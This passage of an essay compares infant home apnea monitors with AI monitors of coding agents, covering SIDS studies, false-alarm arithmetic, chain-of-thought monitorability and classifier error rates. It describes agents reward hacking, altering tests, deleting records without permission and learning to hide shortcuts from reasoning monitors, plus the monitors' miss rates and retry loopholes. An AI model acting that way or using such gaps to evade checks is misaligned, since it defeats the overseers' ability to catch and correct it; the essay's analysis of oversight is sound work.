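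Apparent life-threatening events do not match the pattern of SIDS any better. Sodini and colleagues report that they happen on average 10 weeks earlier than SIDS, and when the baby is awake rather than asleep. They affect boys and girls equally, while SIDS is more common in boys. The most telling difference is that SIDS became much rarer after doctors began to advise parents on safe sleeping, while life-threatening events stayed as common or increased. If most SIDS deaths had begun with such an event, we would expect the events to have become rarer too, unless the advice somehow worked only after an event had started.

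The American Academy of Pediatrics used the CHIME data in its 2003 policy on home monitoring. *Should home apnea monitoring be recommended to prevent SIDS?* (2004), a review for family doctors, advised against monitoring for that purpose because nobody had shown that apnea of prematurity was a precursor of SIDS.

### Pauses as a sign of a vulnerable baby

Long pauses may still be a sign of risk. George Lister, who chaired the CHIME study group, suggested that the extreme events "might be markers of vulnerability, rather than immediate indicators of SIDS." NICHD added that CHIME had tested neither this possibility nor whether home monitoring lowers the SIDS rate.

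Some evidence supports Lister's suggestion. The 11-fold difference in the study of 180,017 infants is what one would expect of a marker. Hunt, Corwin and colleagues, in *Precursors of cardiorespiratory events in infants detected by home memory monitor*, found that CHIME infants with several events had less favourable development at one year than infants with few or none. The pauses may have caused some of the difference, but an underlying weakness could equally have caused both the pauses and the slower development.

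The most worrying group is a small one, babies who stopped breathing in their sleep and seemed to need resuscitation. According to the NIH panel, their death rate may be as high as 10 percent, even with a home monitor. Two or more such episodes may triple the risk. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many more would have died without monitors. But the figure shows that identifying a baby in danger and putting an alarm on it may not be enough to keep it alive.

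The usual explanation of SIDS is consistent with this. Sodini and colleagues describe a baby whose brain does not control breathing and heart rate properly, and who then meets a stress, such as lying face down, that a healthy baby would survive. An immature or damaged control system might also cause breathing pauses on other nights. The pauses and the death would then share a cause, and ending a pause would leave that cause in place.

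The apnea hypothesis could still be right about a few SIDS deaths, since these deaths may have different causes. Sodini and colleagues report that when doctors can find no cause for a life-threatening event, the baby's genes tend to resemble those of SIDS victims. They think such an event could be a precursor to SIDS in some cases, especially if the baby sleeps face down and the mother smoked during pregnancy.

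Supporters of monitors could also answer that only the last apnea matters. A baby might breathe normally for months and then stop once, and no recording made weeks earlier would reveal it. This is a fair objection to all the studies of earlier pauses, but supporters who make it give up the idea that earlier pauses identify the babies who need a monitor. Goldwater (2011), in *A perspective on SIDS pathogenesis*, even doubts that SIDS victims die because their breathing fails. Autopsies usually find tiny bleeds inside the chest but rarely elsewhere, while deaths from stopped breathing often cause them outside the chest too. Goldwater favours infection as the explanation, and admits that his belief in a single underlying process goes against the mainstream view.

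### What an AI monitor's signals precede

An AI monitor can watch an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or the activity inside the model. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent decides to delete some old records without permission. The idea might first affect the activity inside the model, and then a sentence about finding an administrator's password might appear in the chain of thought. Next the agent searches for the password, logs in, and deletes the records.

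The search for the password is a precursor in the strict sense. If the company blocks the search or changes the password, the agent cannot delete the records by this route. Other suspicious actions are at most markers. If an agent skips a test to finish sooner, this may suggest that the same model would take a more dangerous shortcut elsewhere, but making it run the test would not prevent that shortcut.

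A parent touches a baby to end the apnea, so the touch can prevent a death only if the apnea leads to the death. An AI monitor has an advantage because a developer who halts an agent stops everything the agent was about to do, whether or not the flagged sentence or action was a cause of it. For an AI monitor, a marker can therefore be nearly as useful as a precursor, provided it appears in the right session and early enough for someone to act.

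The advantage does not apply to the hope that catching small violations will prevent a later catastrophe, perhaps in another session with another model. Researchers would need a study like Southall's to test that hope, but they have no catastrophes whose earlier records they could examine. A developer could still do a smaller version by collecting its most serious incidents, reading the same agents' records from the days before, and counting how many contained a flag. It would also need records from agents that caused no incident, because a flag that appears in nearly every session would not help predict incidents.

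### How much the written reasoning reveals

Stated intentions look like the best signal, because they come before the action and are in plain language. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) tested them on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. A coding agent might, for example, alter a test so that a faulty program passes. The researchers found that having one language model read another's chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger reasoning model this way.

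Monitoring a model's written reasoning works on hard tasks because a language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it has to write something down. A long plan therefore usually has to be worked out in the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a calculation of this limit by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade a monitor when the task required written reasoning. It also cites tests by Guan and colleagues, who found most current frontier models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable."

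Simple influences are harder to see. Researchers can study them by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model's answer follows the hint, they check whether the chain of thought and the answer each mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such an experiment on open-weight models. Among the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4 percent, and more than 90 percent for two of the models. A monitor should therefore read the reasoning too. But in 11.8 percent of the cases in which the hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so even a monitor that read both without error would have missed them.

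These figures probably do not carry over directly to agents at work, because a model can follow a hint in a single step, without working anything out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which misbehaviour was harder to detect when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning that led to the answer. A monitor would therefore probably do better against an agent that has to plan a long theft of data than against one that makes a single bad choice, such as approving a program it should have rejected.

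The written reasoning can also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer when the model has no incentive to conceal anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* studied reasoning on school mathematics problems, with no monitor and no pressure on the model to make that reasoning look a certain way. Correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. If the written steps do not support the answer, the model must have reached it at least partly in some other way.

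A signal inside the model might reveal what the text leaves out. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared the two in three reasoning models. In an experiment on software security flaws, activation probes found a representation of the relevant information. Removing parts of the internal activity changed the model's behaviour, so the activity was a cause of that behaviour. Yet a monitor that read the text and had the correct answer for comparison did no better than always guessing the most common result.

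In their other experiment, Li and colleagues added a hint that appeared to come from an authority. This time the text monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, but seven analyses of the model's internals could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. They conclude that developers need separate evidence for whether the text reflects the model's computation and for whether a monitor can detect the behaviour. This distinction is close to the one between a precursor and a marker. A text monitor can be useful even if nobody knows how the text is connected to the behaviour, and it may miss a behaviour whose internal cause is known.

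Internal signals might also give an earlier warning. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes tests on an Anthropic model in which an internal pattern that researchers labelled "desperation" rose before the model began reward hacking and fell after it succeeded. This is a second-hand account, and the timing alone does not establish a cause. A difficult task could produce both the pattern and the hacking, in which case suppressing the pattern might not reduce the hacking. Researchers could test this more easily in a model than in babies, by suppressing the pattern in some runs and comparing the rate of hacking with that in other runs.

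### Signals that change under training

Training can change the relation between what an AI system writes and what it does, even when the developer does not intend it. Monitoring a baby, by contrast, does not teach it to hide its apneas. The relation between pauses in breathing and deaths may differ between groups of babies, but measuring it does not change it.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, while honest work earns 1 point 60 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The developer then deducts half a point whenever the chain of thought mentions the shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions is now worth 0.5, less than honest work, as the developer intended. But a shortcut it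 doesn't mention is still worth 1, more than either.

If the model nearly always mentions its shortcuts at first, the penalty will mostly favour honest work. With more training, shortcuts it doesn't mention will turn up by chance, score well and become more common. This would explain why the OpenAI researchers got mixed results when they added a chain-of-thought monitor to the scoring. A small amount of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. Under stronger optimisation pressure, the agents continued to reward hack, but their reasoning looked harmless.

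Google made this mistake unintentionally in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the 61 percent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26 percent. So the reasoning looked much cleaner while the behaviour probably got worse.

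A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, and the 26 percent increase means it took 1,260 in the same number of attempts at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, and the ones it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801. A developer whose monitor caught every mentioned shortcut and nothing else would see an improvement of about 10 percent. With a monitor that only counted suspicious words, the apparent improvement would be much larger.

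Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than training in general. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Even at the end of the run with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its chain of thought remained a useful signal, though a weaker one.

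Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The blogger thezvi had argued for the same rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, after OpenAI's experiments, saying that developers should train only on the final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. A drawback of the rule is that it excludes a method that does improve behaviour when developers use it lightly.

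Following the rule may not be enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by Haskins and colleagues, who trained models only on documents that described a monitor. The models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their reasoning, even though nobody had penalized that reasoning. Developers can also influence the signal without training on it directly. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one its monitor flags least often, it may be choosing the best-behaved version or the one that writes least about what it does.

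Doctors could still rely on Southall's recordings years after he made them, but a measurement of how much a model's reasoning reveals applies only to that model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for a chain of five conditions, from whether the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks to whether the monitor catches harm. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

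Such disclosures depend on having the right tests when a model comes out. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, an ability that would help a model keep signs of misbehaviour out of that text. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

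## False alarms and what one alarm is worth

Most home monitor alarms sounded when the baby had neither apnea nor a slow heart rate. AI monitors are likely to have a similar problem, because if real incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless sessions. The value of one alarm depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how rare real incidents are.

### Three kinds of unhelpful alarm

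A home apnea monitor can sound an alarm when the baby needs no help. The cause may be a technical fault, such as an electrode slipping off the baby's chest and cutting off the signal. It may be a misread signal, where the electrodes are in place but the baby is breathing too quietly for the monitor to register the breaths. The alarm may also be a correct reading of something harmless, as when a baby stops breathing for 20 seconds and then starts again without help.

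AI monitors can go wrong in the same ways. If a session's record is incomplete, it may include a command to delete a database but not the earlier message in which the user asked for the deletion. Even with a complete record, the monitor may flag an honest failure as cheating, for example when an agent misunderstands a test and wrongly reports that a program works. And sometimes an agent does send files to an outside server, as the flag indicates, because the user wanted it to.

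Better equipment prevents only some false alarms. A more secure electrode prevents loose leads, and better signal processing can pick up quiet breathing, but a monitor with perfect sensors would still sound for every harmless 20-second pause. To prevent those alarms, someone has to change the limit or find a better sign of danger.

### What the event recorders showed

Before monitors had event recorders, doctors mostly had to rely on parents' accounts of what had happened during an alarm. In *Assessing validity of infant monitor alarms with event recording*, Weese-Mayer, Brouillette and colleagues (1989) reviewed 14,131 recorded events from 83 patients, or about 170 per baby. Movement or a loose lead caused 69 percent of the events, and another 23 percent were false alarms of other kinds. Only 8 percent came from real apnea or bradycardia.

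Just over half of the babies had no real event, so every recorded alarm their parents answered was false. Securing every electrode and keeping every baby still would have prevented most of the alarms, but nearly three quarters of the rest would have been false.

Even the 8 percent figure overstates how many alarms signalled danger, because it counts every real pause in breathing or slow heart rate, including harmless ones. CHIME later showed that healthy babies often cross the alarm limits too. Suppose the babies in this study had a 1 percent risk of dying of SIDS, several times the American average at the time. With 170 alarms per baby, there would be one death for every 17,000 alarms, and the monitor might not sound before that death.

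Parents could not reliably tell which alarms were real. *Parental Reports of Apnea and Bradycardia*, published in 1991, followed 155 younger siblings of SIDS victims through their first 20 weeks and compared the parents' reports with the event recorder's data. The researchers counted a report only if the baby was asleep and the equipment seemed to be working. They counted a slow heart rate only if the parent had also seen the baby turn pale or blue, or had stimulated the baby.

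The recordings confirmed none of the reported apneas. The alarm was set to sound after a 20-second pause in breathing, but no recording showed a pause of even 15 seconds. The recordings confirmed 3 of the 422 reported episodes of bradycardia, although five seconds of slow heartbeat would have been enough to count as an episode.

A parent who wakes to an alarm usually finds the baby breathing, cannot see what happened in the previous minute, and may reasonably conclude that the baby has just recovered. But the result casts doubt on any research that relied on parents' accounts to count breathing episodes, probably including some of the higher estimates of how common apparent life-threatening events are.

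Doctors also needed to know what healthy babies do at home in order to interpret a recording. *Home documented monitoring of cardiorespiratory pattern and oxygen saturation in healthy infants* (1996) provided the first normal limits, from 88 infants. It reports 527 episodes in which blood oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, fell below 90 percent. The median episode lasted 5 seconds and the longest 183, and only 39 lasted more than 10 seconds.

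An alarm that sounded as soon as oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent would have gone off 527 times for healthy babies. Waiting 10 seconds would have cut that to 39, a 93 percent reduction, but the alarm would also sound 10 seconds later for a baby in real danger.

### Positive predictive value

The share of alarms or flags that are real events is called the positive predictive value. For apnea and bradycardia in the 1989 study, it was 8 percent. For any monitor, it follows from the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the base rate:

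positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all sessions that contain a real incident and are flagged. The denominator is the share of all sessions that are flagged for any reason.

Suppose an AI monitor processes one million sessions, of which 100 contain a real incident. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, it flags 90 of them. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1 percent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. About 8 percent of its roughly 1,090 flags are real. The table shows how this percentage changes if incidents are rarer, or if the developer sets a stricter threshold for flagging. The effect of the stricter threshold is invented for illustration, since it differs from monitor to monitor.

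| Case | Real incidents per million sessions | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Incidents ten times rarer | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

When incidents become rarer, the number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all sessions were already harmless. If developers train their agents to misbehave a tenth as often, the agents are safer, but each flag is also about a tenth as likely to be real, so reviewers do almost as much work to find far fewer incidents.

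The stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be real, but the monitor now misses 40 incidents instead of 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed incident does. For half of the flags to be real without loss of sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.009 percent, or about one harmless session in 11,000.

A flag that is 92 percent likely to be wrong can still be very informative. In the starting case, a randomly chosen session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an incident, while a flagged session has a chance of about 1 in 12, roughly 800 times higher. That is ample reason to look at the session, but a poor reason to accuse anyone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for customers whose agents it monitors, likewise treats a flag as a sign that the agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent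 disobeyed instructions or that the user broke a rule.

A flagging rule can also do well on one set of sessions and badly on another, so testing it on only one set can mislead a developer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that flags a session if it judges at least one action malicious or at least three suspicious. The rule about three suspicious actions added eight correct detections and one false positive on one set of sessions, but two correct detections and five false positives on another.

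### Published figures for AI monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor on its staff's coding agents had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of sessions in the monitor's first five months. Many of the alerts came from people deliberately testing the monitor.

The figures give an upper limit on the false positive rate for alerts of this grade. If there were 20 million sessions and every alert was wrong, the rate would be 0.005 percent, which is very low. The actual rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, because the total does not separate false alerts from real ones. The total also leaves out any lower-grade alerts. A low total is also easy to achieve, since a monitor that never flags anything has no false positives.

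The figures also don show how far to trust an alert. When a test sets off an alert, the monitor has correctly detected staged behaviour. If 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests, the other 400 might include 360 cases of real misbehaviour or only 40, and the published total would be the same. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish how many alerts people confirmed when they checked them.

The action check in Claude Code blocks or allows individual actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user authorised.

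Because the 0.4 percent applies to each action, the rate for a whole session is higher. If a long session involves 100 such actions and the errors are independent, the check has a 33 percent chance of wrongly blocking at least one of them. A reader comparing monitors therefore needs to know whether a rate is per action or per session.

The 52 dangerous actions may have been unusually easy to recognise, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The check did much worse in an outside test. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and the check blocked only 27 of these. It also blocked 22 of the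 111 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 19.8 percent.

In that experiment, 27 of the 49 blocked actions, or 55 percent, were unauthorised. That share is much higher than 8 percent, but no higher than the share of all actions that were unauthorised, which was 56 percent. Blocking actions at random would have done about as well, so a block gave almost no information about whether an action was authorised. Part of the reason is that Claude Code allows some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, without running the classifier. But among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

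Neither test gives the error rate for ordinary use. The experiment concentrated on difficult cases, Anthropic's own sample of dangerous actions was small, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers refused the command 143 times, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). After simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

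These are real improvements in sensitivity, but the article gives no new false positive rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would also have caught all 1,053. The closest figure is from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10 percent of sessions included a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work. The figure is equally consistent with a classifier whose blocks are mostly wrong, because nobody has published how many were correct.

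When misbehaviour is common, a monitor can be much less accurate and still give trustworthy flags. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent got the right answer to a test task without doing the work, usually by making up a value that happened to match. This occurred in about one run in eight for two Claude models and in half the runs for OpenAI's GPT-Sol. The researchers checked 63 of the detector's flags by hand, and all were correct.

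They also inserted the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent did could have produced the value, and 2 of 45 in which the agent's own code had written it. The second figure is a false positive rate of about 4 percent, about 40 times the rate in the worked example. If the same detector were used to look for incidents that occur once in 10,000 sessions, only about one flag in 470 would be real. A monitor's record on a test where cheating is common is therefore a poor guide to what share of its flags will be real in everyday use.

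The total number of false flags can be a problem even when a large share of the flags are real. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of reward hacking in agents' records but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real detections. Doctors in 1989 would have welcomed that positive predictive value of 40 percent, but OpenTools concludes that human reviewers could not keep up at scale.

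All these calculations need a base rate, which is hard to measure for rare events. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* addressed this by having AI judges check 8,600 real transcripts for misbehaviour such as agents exaggerating their success. That sample is large enough to measure common misbehaviour, but if serious incidents happen once in 10,000 sessions, it would probably contain at most one. The judges also make mistakes. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, a judge would flag about 86 of 8,600 clean transcripts, so researchers have to check the positives by hand before treating the total as a base rate.

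### Remedies and their costs

An event recorder lets a doctor see afterwards that an alarm was false, although the alarm may still wake people. In the 1989 study, the recordings allowed doctors to stop monitoring 49 percent of patients. For others, the recordings led doctors to change the alarm settings or reassure the parents. *Cardiorespiratory monitoring* (1991), a review, argued that recorders should become standard and that shorter periods of monitoring would save more than the recorders cost.

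Someone also has to interpret the recordings, and experts may disagree. *Agreement among raters in assessment of physiologic waveforms* notes that many reports of babies' breathing patterns at home had been published, but there were no data on whether experts would describe the same pattern in the same way. In the study, four experienced investigators and five trained technicians assessed 88 recordings. The technicians then received more training and assessed another 113.

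AI developers can have the equivalent of an event recorder with little extra effort, since an agent's work already exists as text. Their customers may get less information. According to OpenAI, an alert to a customer contains at most a category of concern, not a transcript or a full report, and sometimes it gives no reason. Customers who have not kept their own records may be unable to tell whether the alert was false.

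Claude Code reduces false positives with a second check. A model first gives a one-word answer on whether to block an action, and it is told to block when in doubt. It reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, only if the answer is yes. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, or about 850 in the sample of 10,000. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, or about 40. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

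Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. About 1 percent of blocks would be correct with the first stage alone, and about 17 percent with both stages. The second stage removes 95 percent of the false positives but also about 11 percent of the correct blocks. This is probably worthwhile for a tool that people use all day. It might not be for a system that controls a power station, where the developer could use the first stage alone and accept more interruptions.

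A parent who answers an infant alarm also acts as a second-stage check, but the recordings of the 155 siblings showed that this check is ineffective. The parent arrives after the event and sees only the baby's condition at that point. Claude Code's second stage, by contrast, has the same information as the first and more time to analyze it.

A more capable monitor can also help with misread signals. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether three models could distinguish agents that had tried to exploit a flaw in a task from agents that had honestly failed at it, and the most capable model did this best. Each model also attempted the task itself, as a measure of its capability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded in nine of ten attempts, while the two smaller models succeeded in two and none. It makes sense that a model that can do the task is better at recognising an honest failure.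 Even so, the study's main criterion for success allowed false alarms on up to 20 percent of honest failures, which would be far too many for a monitor that covers millions of sessions.

A developer can also grade flags by severity, so that people deal with the worst ones first. At OpenAI, high-priority alerts immediately page the security and research teams. SecurityWeek reports that the teams must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is sensible if the possible harm is grave, but any false alarm that the teams can't disprove in time interrupts someone's work.

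Grading does not reduce the number of false alarms. A grade also measures how bad an incident would be, not how likely the flag is to be right. A monitor might give its highest grade to a suspected data theft on very weak evidence, and a low grade to a small lie that is well documented. A real incident that gets a low grade by mistake may go unread for a long time.

### When false flags are cheap

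The best reply to this arithmetic is that a high share of false flags does not matter if checking them is easy. When a home monitor gave a false alarm, a parent had to get out of bed to check the baby, and no machine could do it instead. An AI system can check most flags automatically, at any hour, and pass on only the few it cannot resolve.

In Claude Code, for example, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. Anthropic reports that a false positive therefore usually leads to just one retry. The system stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A 0.4 percent false positive rate would be a serious nuisance if each error ended the session, but with retries most users will hardly notice it.

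The reply is weaker where a flag stops the whole task. OpenAI warns that its interface for outside developers has no general way to resume a conversation that misalignment monitoring has stopped. Someone has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, review any changes, and presumably start again. One false flag could waste several hours of the agent's work.

Easy retries also carry a risk, because each one gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If every attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that has blocked an action once will tend to block a similar one, but the risk still justifies the limit on consecutive blocks.

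The base rate has its full effect on human review. If each of the 1,090 flags in the worked example took a person 30 minutes, the review would take 545 hours, or about six hours for each real incident found. A company could easily justify that for incidents that were at all serious. If incidents were ten times rarer, finding each one would take about 56 hours, which might still be justified for an agent stealing data but hardly for one that skipped a test. Automated checks can reduce the review time by clearing most of the flags first, provided that the developer regularly has people read a sample of the cleared ones.

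## Missed events, late alarms and failed rescues

A false alarm costs a family some sleep, but a missed event may cost the baby's life. A monitor can also detect a dangerous pause and still save nobody, because an alarm leads to a rescue only if five things happen:

1. The monitor is in use.
2. It senses the event.
3. The alarm sounds in time.
4. Someone responds.
5. The response works.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. All five then succeed only 59 percent of the time. If the family uses the monitor for only half of the baby's sleep, the figure drops to 33 percent, and even a perfect sensor would raise it only to 36 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a better sensor can do on its own.

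### Monitors that families did not use

*Sudden infant death and home monitors* (Meny, Blackmon and colleagues, 1988) examined ten sudden infant deaths over two years in families that had a home monitor available. Nine of the deaths were due to SIDS. At least six of the ten families, and probably eight, had not followed proper monitoring technique.

Two to four of the families apparently used their monitors properly and their babies still died, so proper use might not have saved the others. The infants who died were also more likely than a comparison group of 211 infants on home monitors to have a chronic lung disease called bronchopulmonary dysplasia or to have survived a severe life-threatening event, and their mothers were more likely to have smoked during pregnancy. These babies were probably in greater danger with or without a monitor. Blaming the deaths on poor use would also require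 knowing how many families in the comparison group used their monitors just as badly and had babies who lived.

Some families used their monitors for most of the day. *Assessment of compliance with home cardiorespiratory monitoring in infants* (Silvestri, Hufford and colleagues, 1995) reports on 67 infants whose monitors recorded their own hours of operation. Of these infants, 58 were monitored for at least part of every day, and the median was 15.5 hours a day. The researchers called this excellent. But a quarter of the infants were monitored for no more than about 10.5 hours a day. The recordings also covered a median of only 11 days at home, when parents were probably at their most careful.

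### Pauses that the monitor did not sense

Impedance monitors cannot sense obstructive apnea directly. This matters because the most common form of apnea in infants is mixed, typically a central pause followed by an obstructive one. If a baby's chest is still for 12 seconds and then moves against a blocked airway for another 15, the baby gets no air for 27 seconds. A monitor with a 20-second limit registers a 12-second pause, restarts its timer and stays silent, unless the baby's heart slows enough to set off the heart-rate alarm.

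Some newer consumer devices also rely on chest movement. One is the Goldilocks suit, a singlet with a motion sensor over the lower chest that sends alerts to a parent's phone. In *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device*, Noone, Bailey and colleagues (2026) put the suit on a resuscitation mannequin, pumped air into the mannequin for 30 seconds, and then stopped. They did this 30 times at each of five pressures, with higher pressures moving the chest further.

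The suit worked best at a pressure of 20 centimetres of water, where it recognised the breathing every time and detected 94 percent of the pauses that followed. At 5 centimetres, the shallowest breathing in the test, it correctly detected only 3 percent of events. Healthy babies at rest breathe quietly and shallowly, so a parent would need the device to work in these conditions.

The 3 percent figure comes from a mannequin on a pump and may not apply to a real baby. But using a mannequin let the researchers stop the breathing 150 times, which nobody could do to an infant. The founder of the company that makes the suit was a co-author and analysed the data without knowing when the mannequin was being ventilated. Because he had no obvious reason to want a poor result, this one is more believable.

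Measuring oxygen instead of movement avoids the blocked-airway problem, but consumer oximeters can also miss events. Noone and colleagues cite a comparison of two such devices with a hospital-grade monitor in 30 infants. In 5 of 12 infants whose blood oxygen fell too low, the Owlet Smart Sock 2 gave a normal reading for at least one episode. The Baby Vida detected none of the episodes that the hospital monitor found in 14 infants.

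### Late alarms and failed rescues

In the mannequin test, the phone alert came between 30 and 82 seconds after the air stopped. Some of this delay is built in, because the app analyses movement in 30-second blocks. A poor wireless connection may explain some of the rest. A parent who needed another 30 seconds to wake and reach the cot could arrive nearly two minutes after the baby had stopped breathing.

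Older monitors also had faults of this kind. *Underreporting of Serious Problems With a Home Apnea Monitor* (1990), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, reports that one model had a six-second delay between its warning light and its sound. The manufacturer, Aequitron Medical, recalled another model in 1988 after 24 reports of alarm failure among 4,800 units. The fault was likely to occur only on battery power, so a family could test the alarm on mains power and find nothing wrong. The company recommended using mains power and checking the alarm daily until a permanent repair was available.

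Failures to respond are harder to document. GAO examined Aequitron's complaint records, which include three deaths in which an alarm had sounded. The entries are brief and do not show whether anyone heard the alarm, how quickly they came or what they did. A death would be recorded the same way whether a parent slept through the alarm or came at once but could not revive the baby.

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California found that some babies had stopped breathing in their sleep and set off their monitors, but could not be revived. One explanation is that something else, such as a heart defect, was already killing these babies and their breathing stopped as a result. If so, a faster response from a parent could not have saved them, but a monitor that detected the underlying problem earlier might have.

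### Seventy complaints and seven reports

Aequitron introduced its Model 8200 home monitor in 1982 and distributed about 30,000 of them by 1987. In 1989, after a tip to its fraud hotline, GAO examined the company's complaint records. It found 70 complaints alleging a patient's death, while the FDA had received reports of only seven deaths.

Fourteen of the complaints predated a rule that required manufacturers to report such cases. The company did not report at least 51 of the other 56 until the FDA began to take action, though it may not have been required to report all of them. When FDA inspectors checked part of the records in 1988, they found ten complaints that the company should have reported, four of which alleged a death.

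Aequitron tested the monitors that customers returned and found most of them "in-spec", or working as designed. Most of the entries give no detail beyond the word "death". At least a dozen mention that no alarm sounded, and two mention that the monitor was not in use.

A monitor can miss a fatal event and still pass every later test. In an obstructive apnea the chest keeps moving, so a monitor can miss the event without being faulty. When a technician later simulates a still chest, the alarm sounds after 20 seconds and the monitor passes. GAO noted in a footnote that an apnea monitor may fail to detect an event because of the limits of its technology, and that later testing may not find a broken part.

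Aequitron's reporting policy made such misses even harder to see. The company reported a parent's complaint only if its own tests confirmed a malfunction. By September 1989 the FDA had 271 reports of malfunctions on this model, all confirmed by the company's tests. It also had the seven reports of deaths, but the tests had not confirmed a fault in any of those monitors. The policy therefore alerted the FDA to broken monitors but tended to leave out those that had worked as designed and still missed the event. GAO considered the confirmation requirement improper, and the FDA's parent department agreed that the agency had been wrong to accept it.

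Under the official rule, a parent's complaint might not need reporting if the baby was not connected to the monitor, or if the alarm alerted someone who then could not revive the baby. This makes sense for a regulator looking for faulty devices. But anyone who wants to know whether monitoring saves lives also needs to count those deaths, because either the first step, connecting the baby, or the last step, reviving the baby, failed.

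GAO did not investigate the individual deaths and could not establish that the Model 8200 caused any of them. If each of the 30,000 monitors went to one baby with the average American SIDS risk of the time, about 2 in 1,000, we would expect about 60 deaths even if every device worked perfectly and prevented nothing. Many of the babies were at higher risk, so the expected number would be greater. Seventy complaints are therefore not surprising, but they aren't reassuring either, since some families may have lost a baby without complaining to the manufacturer.

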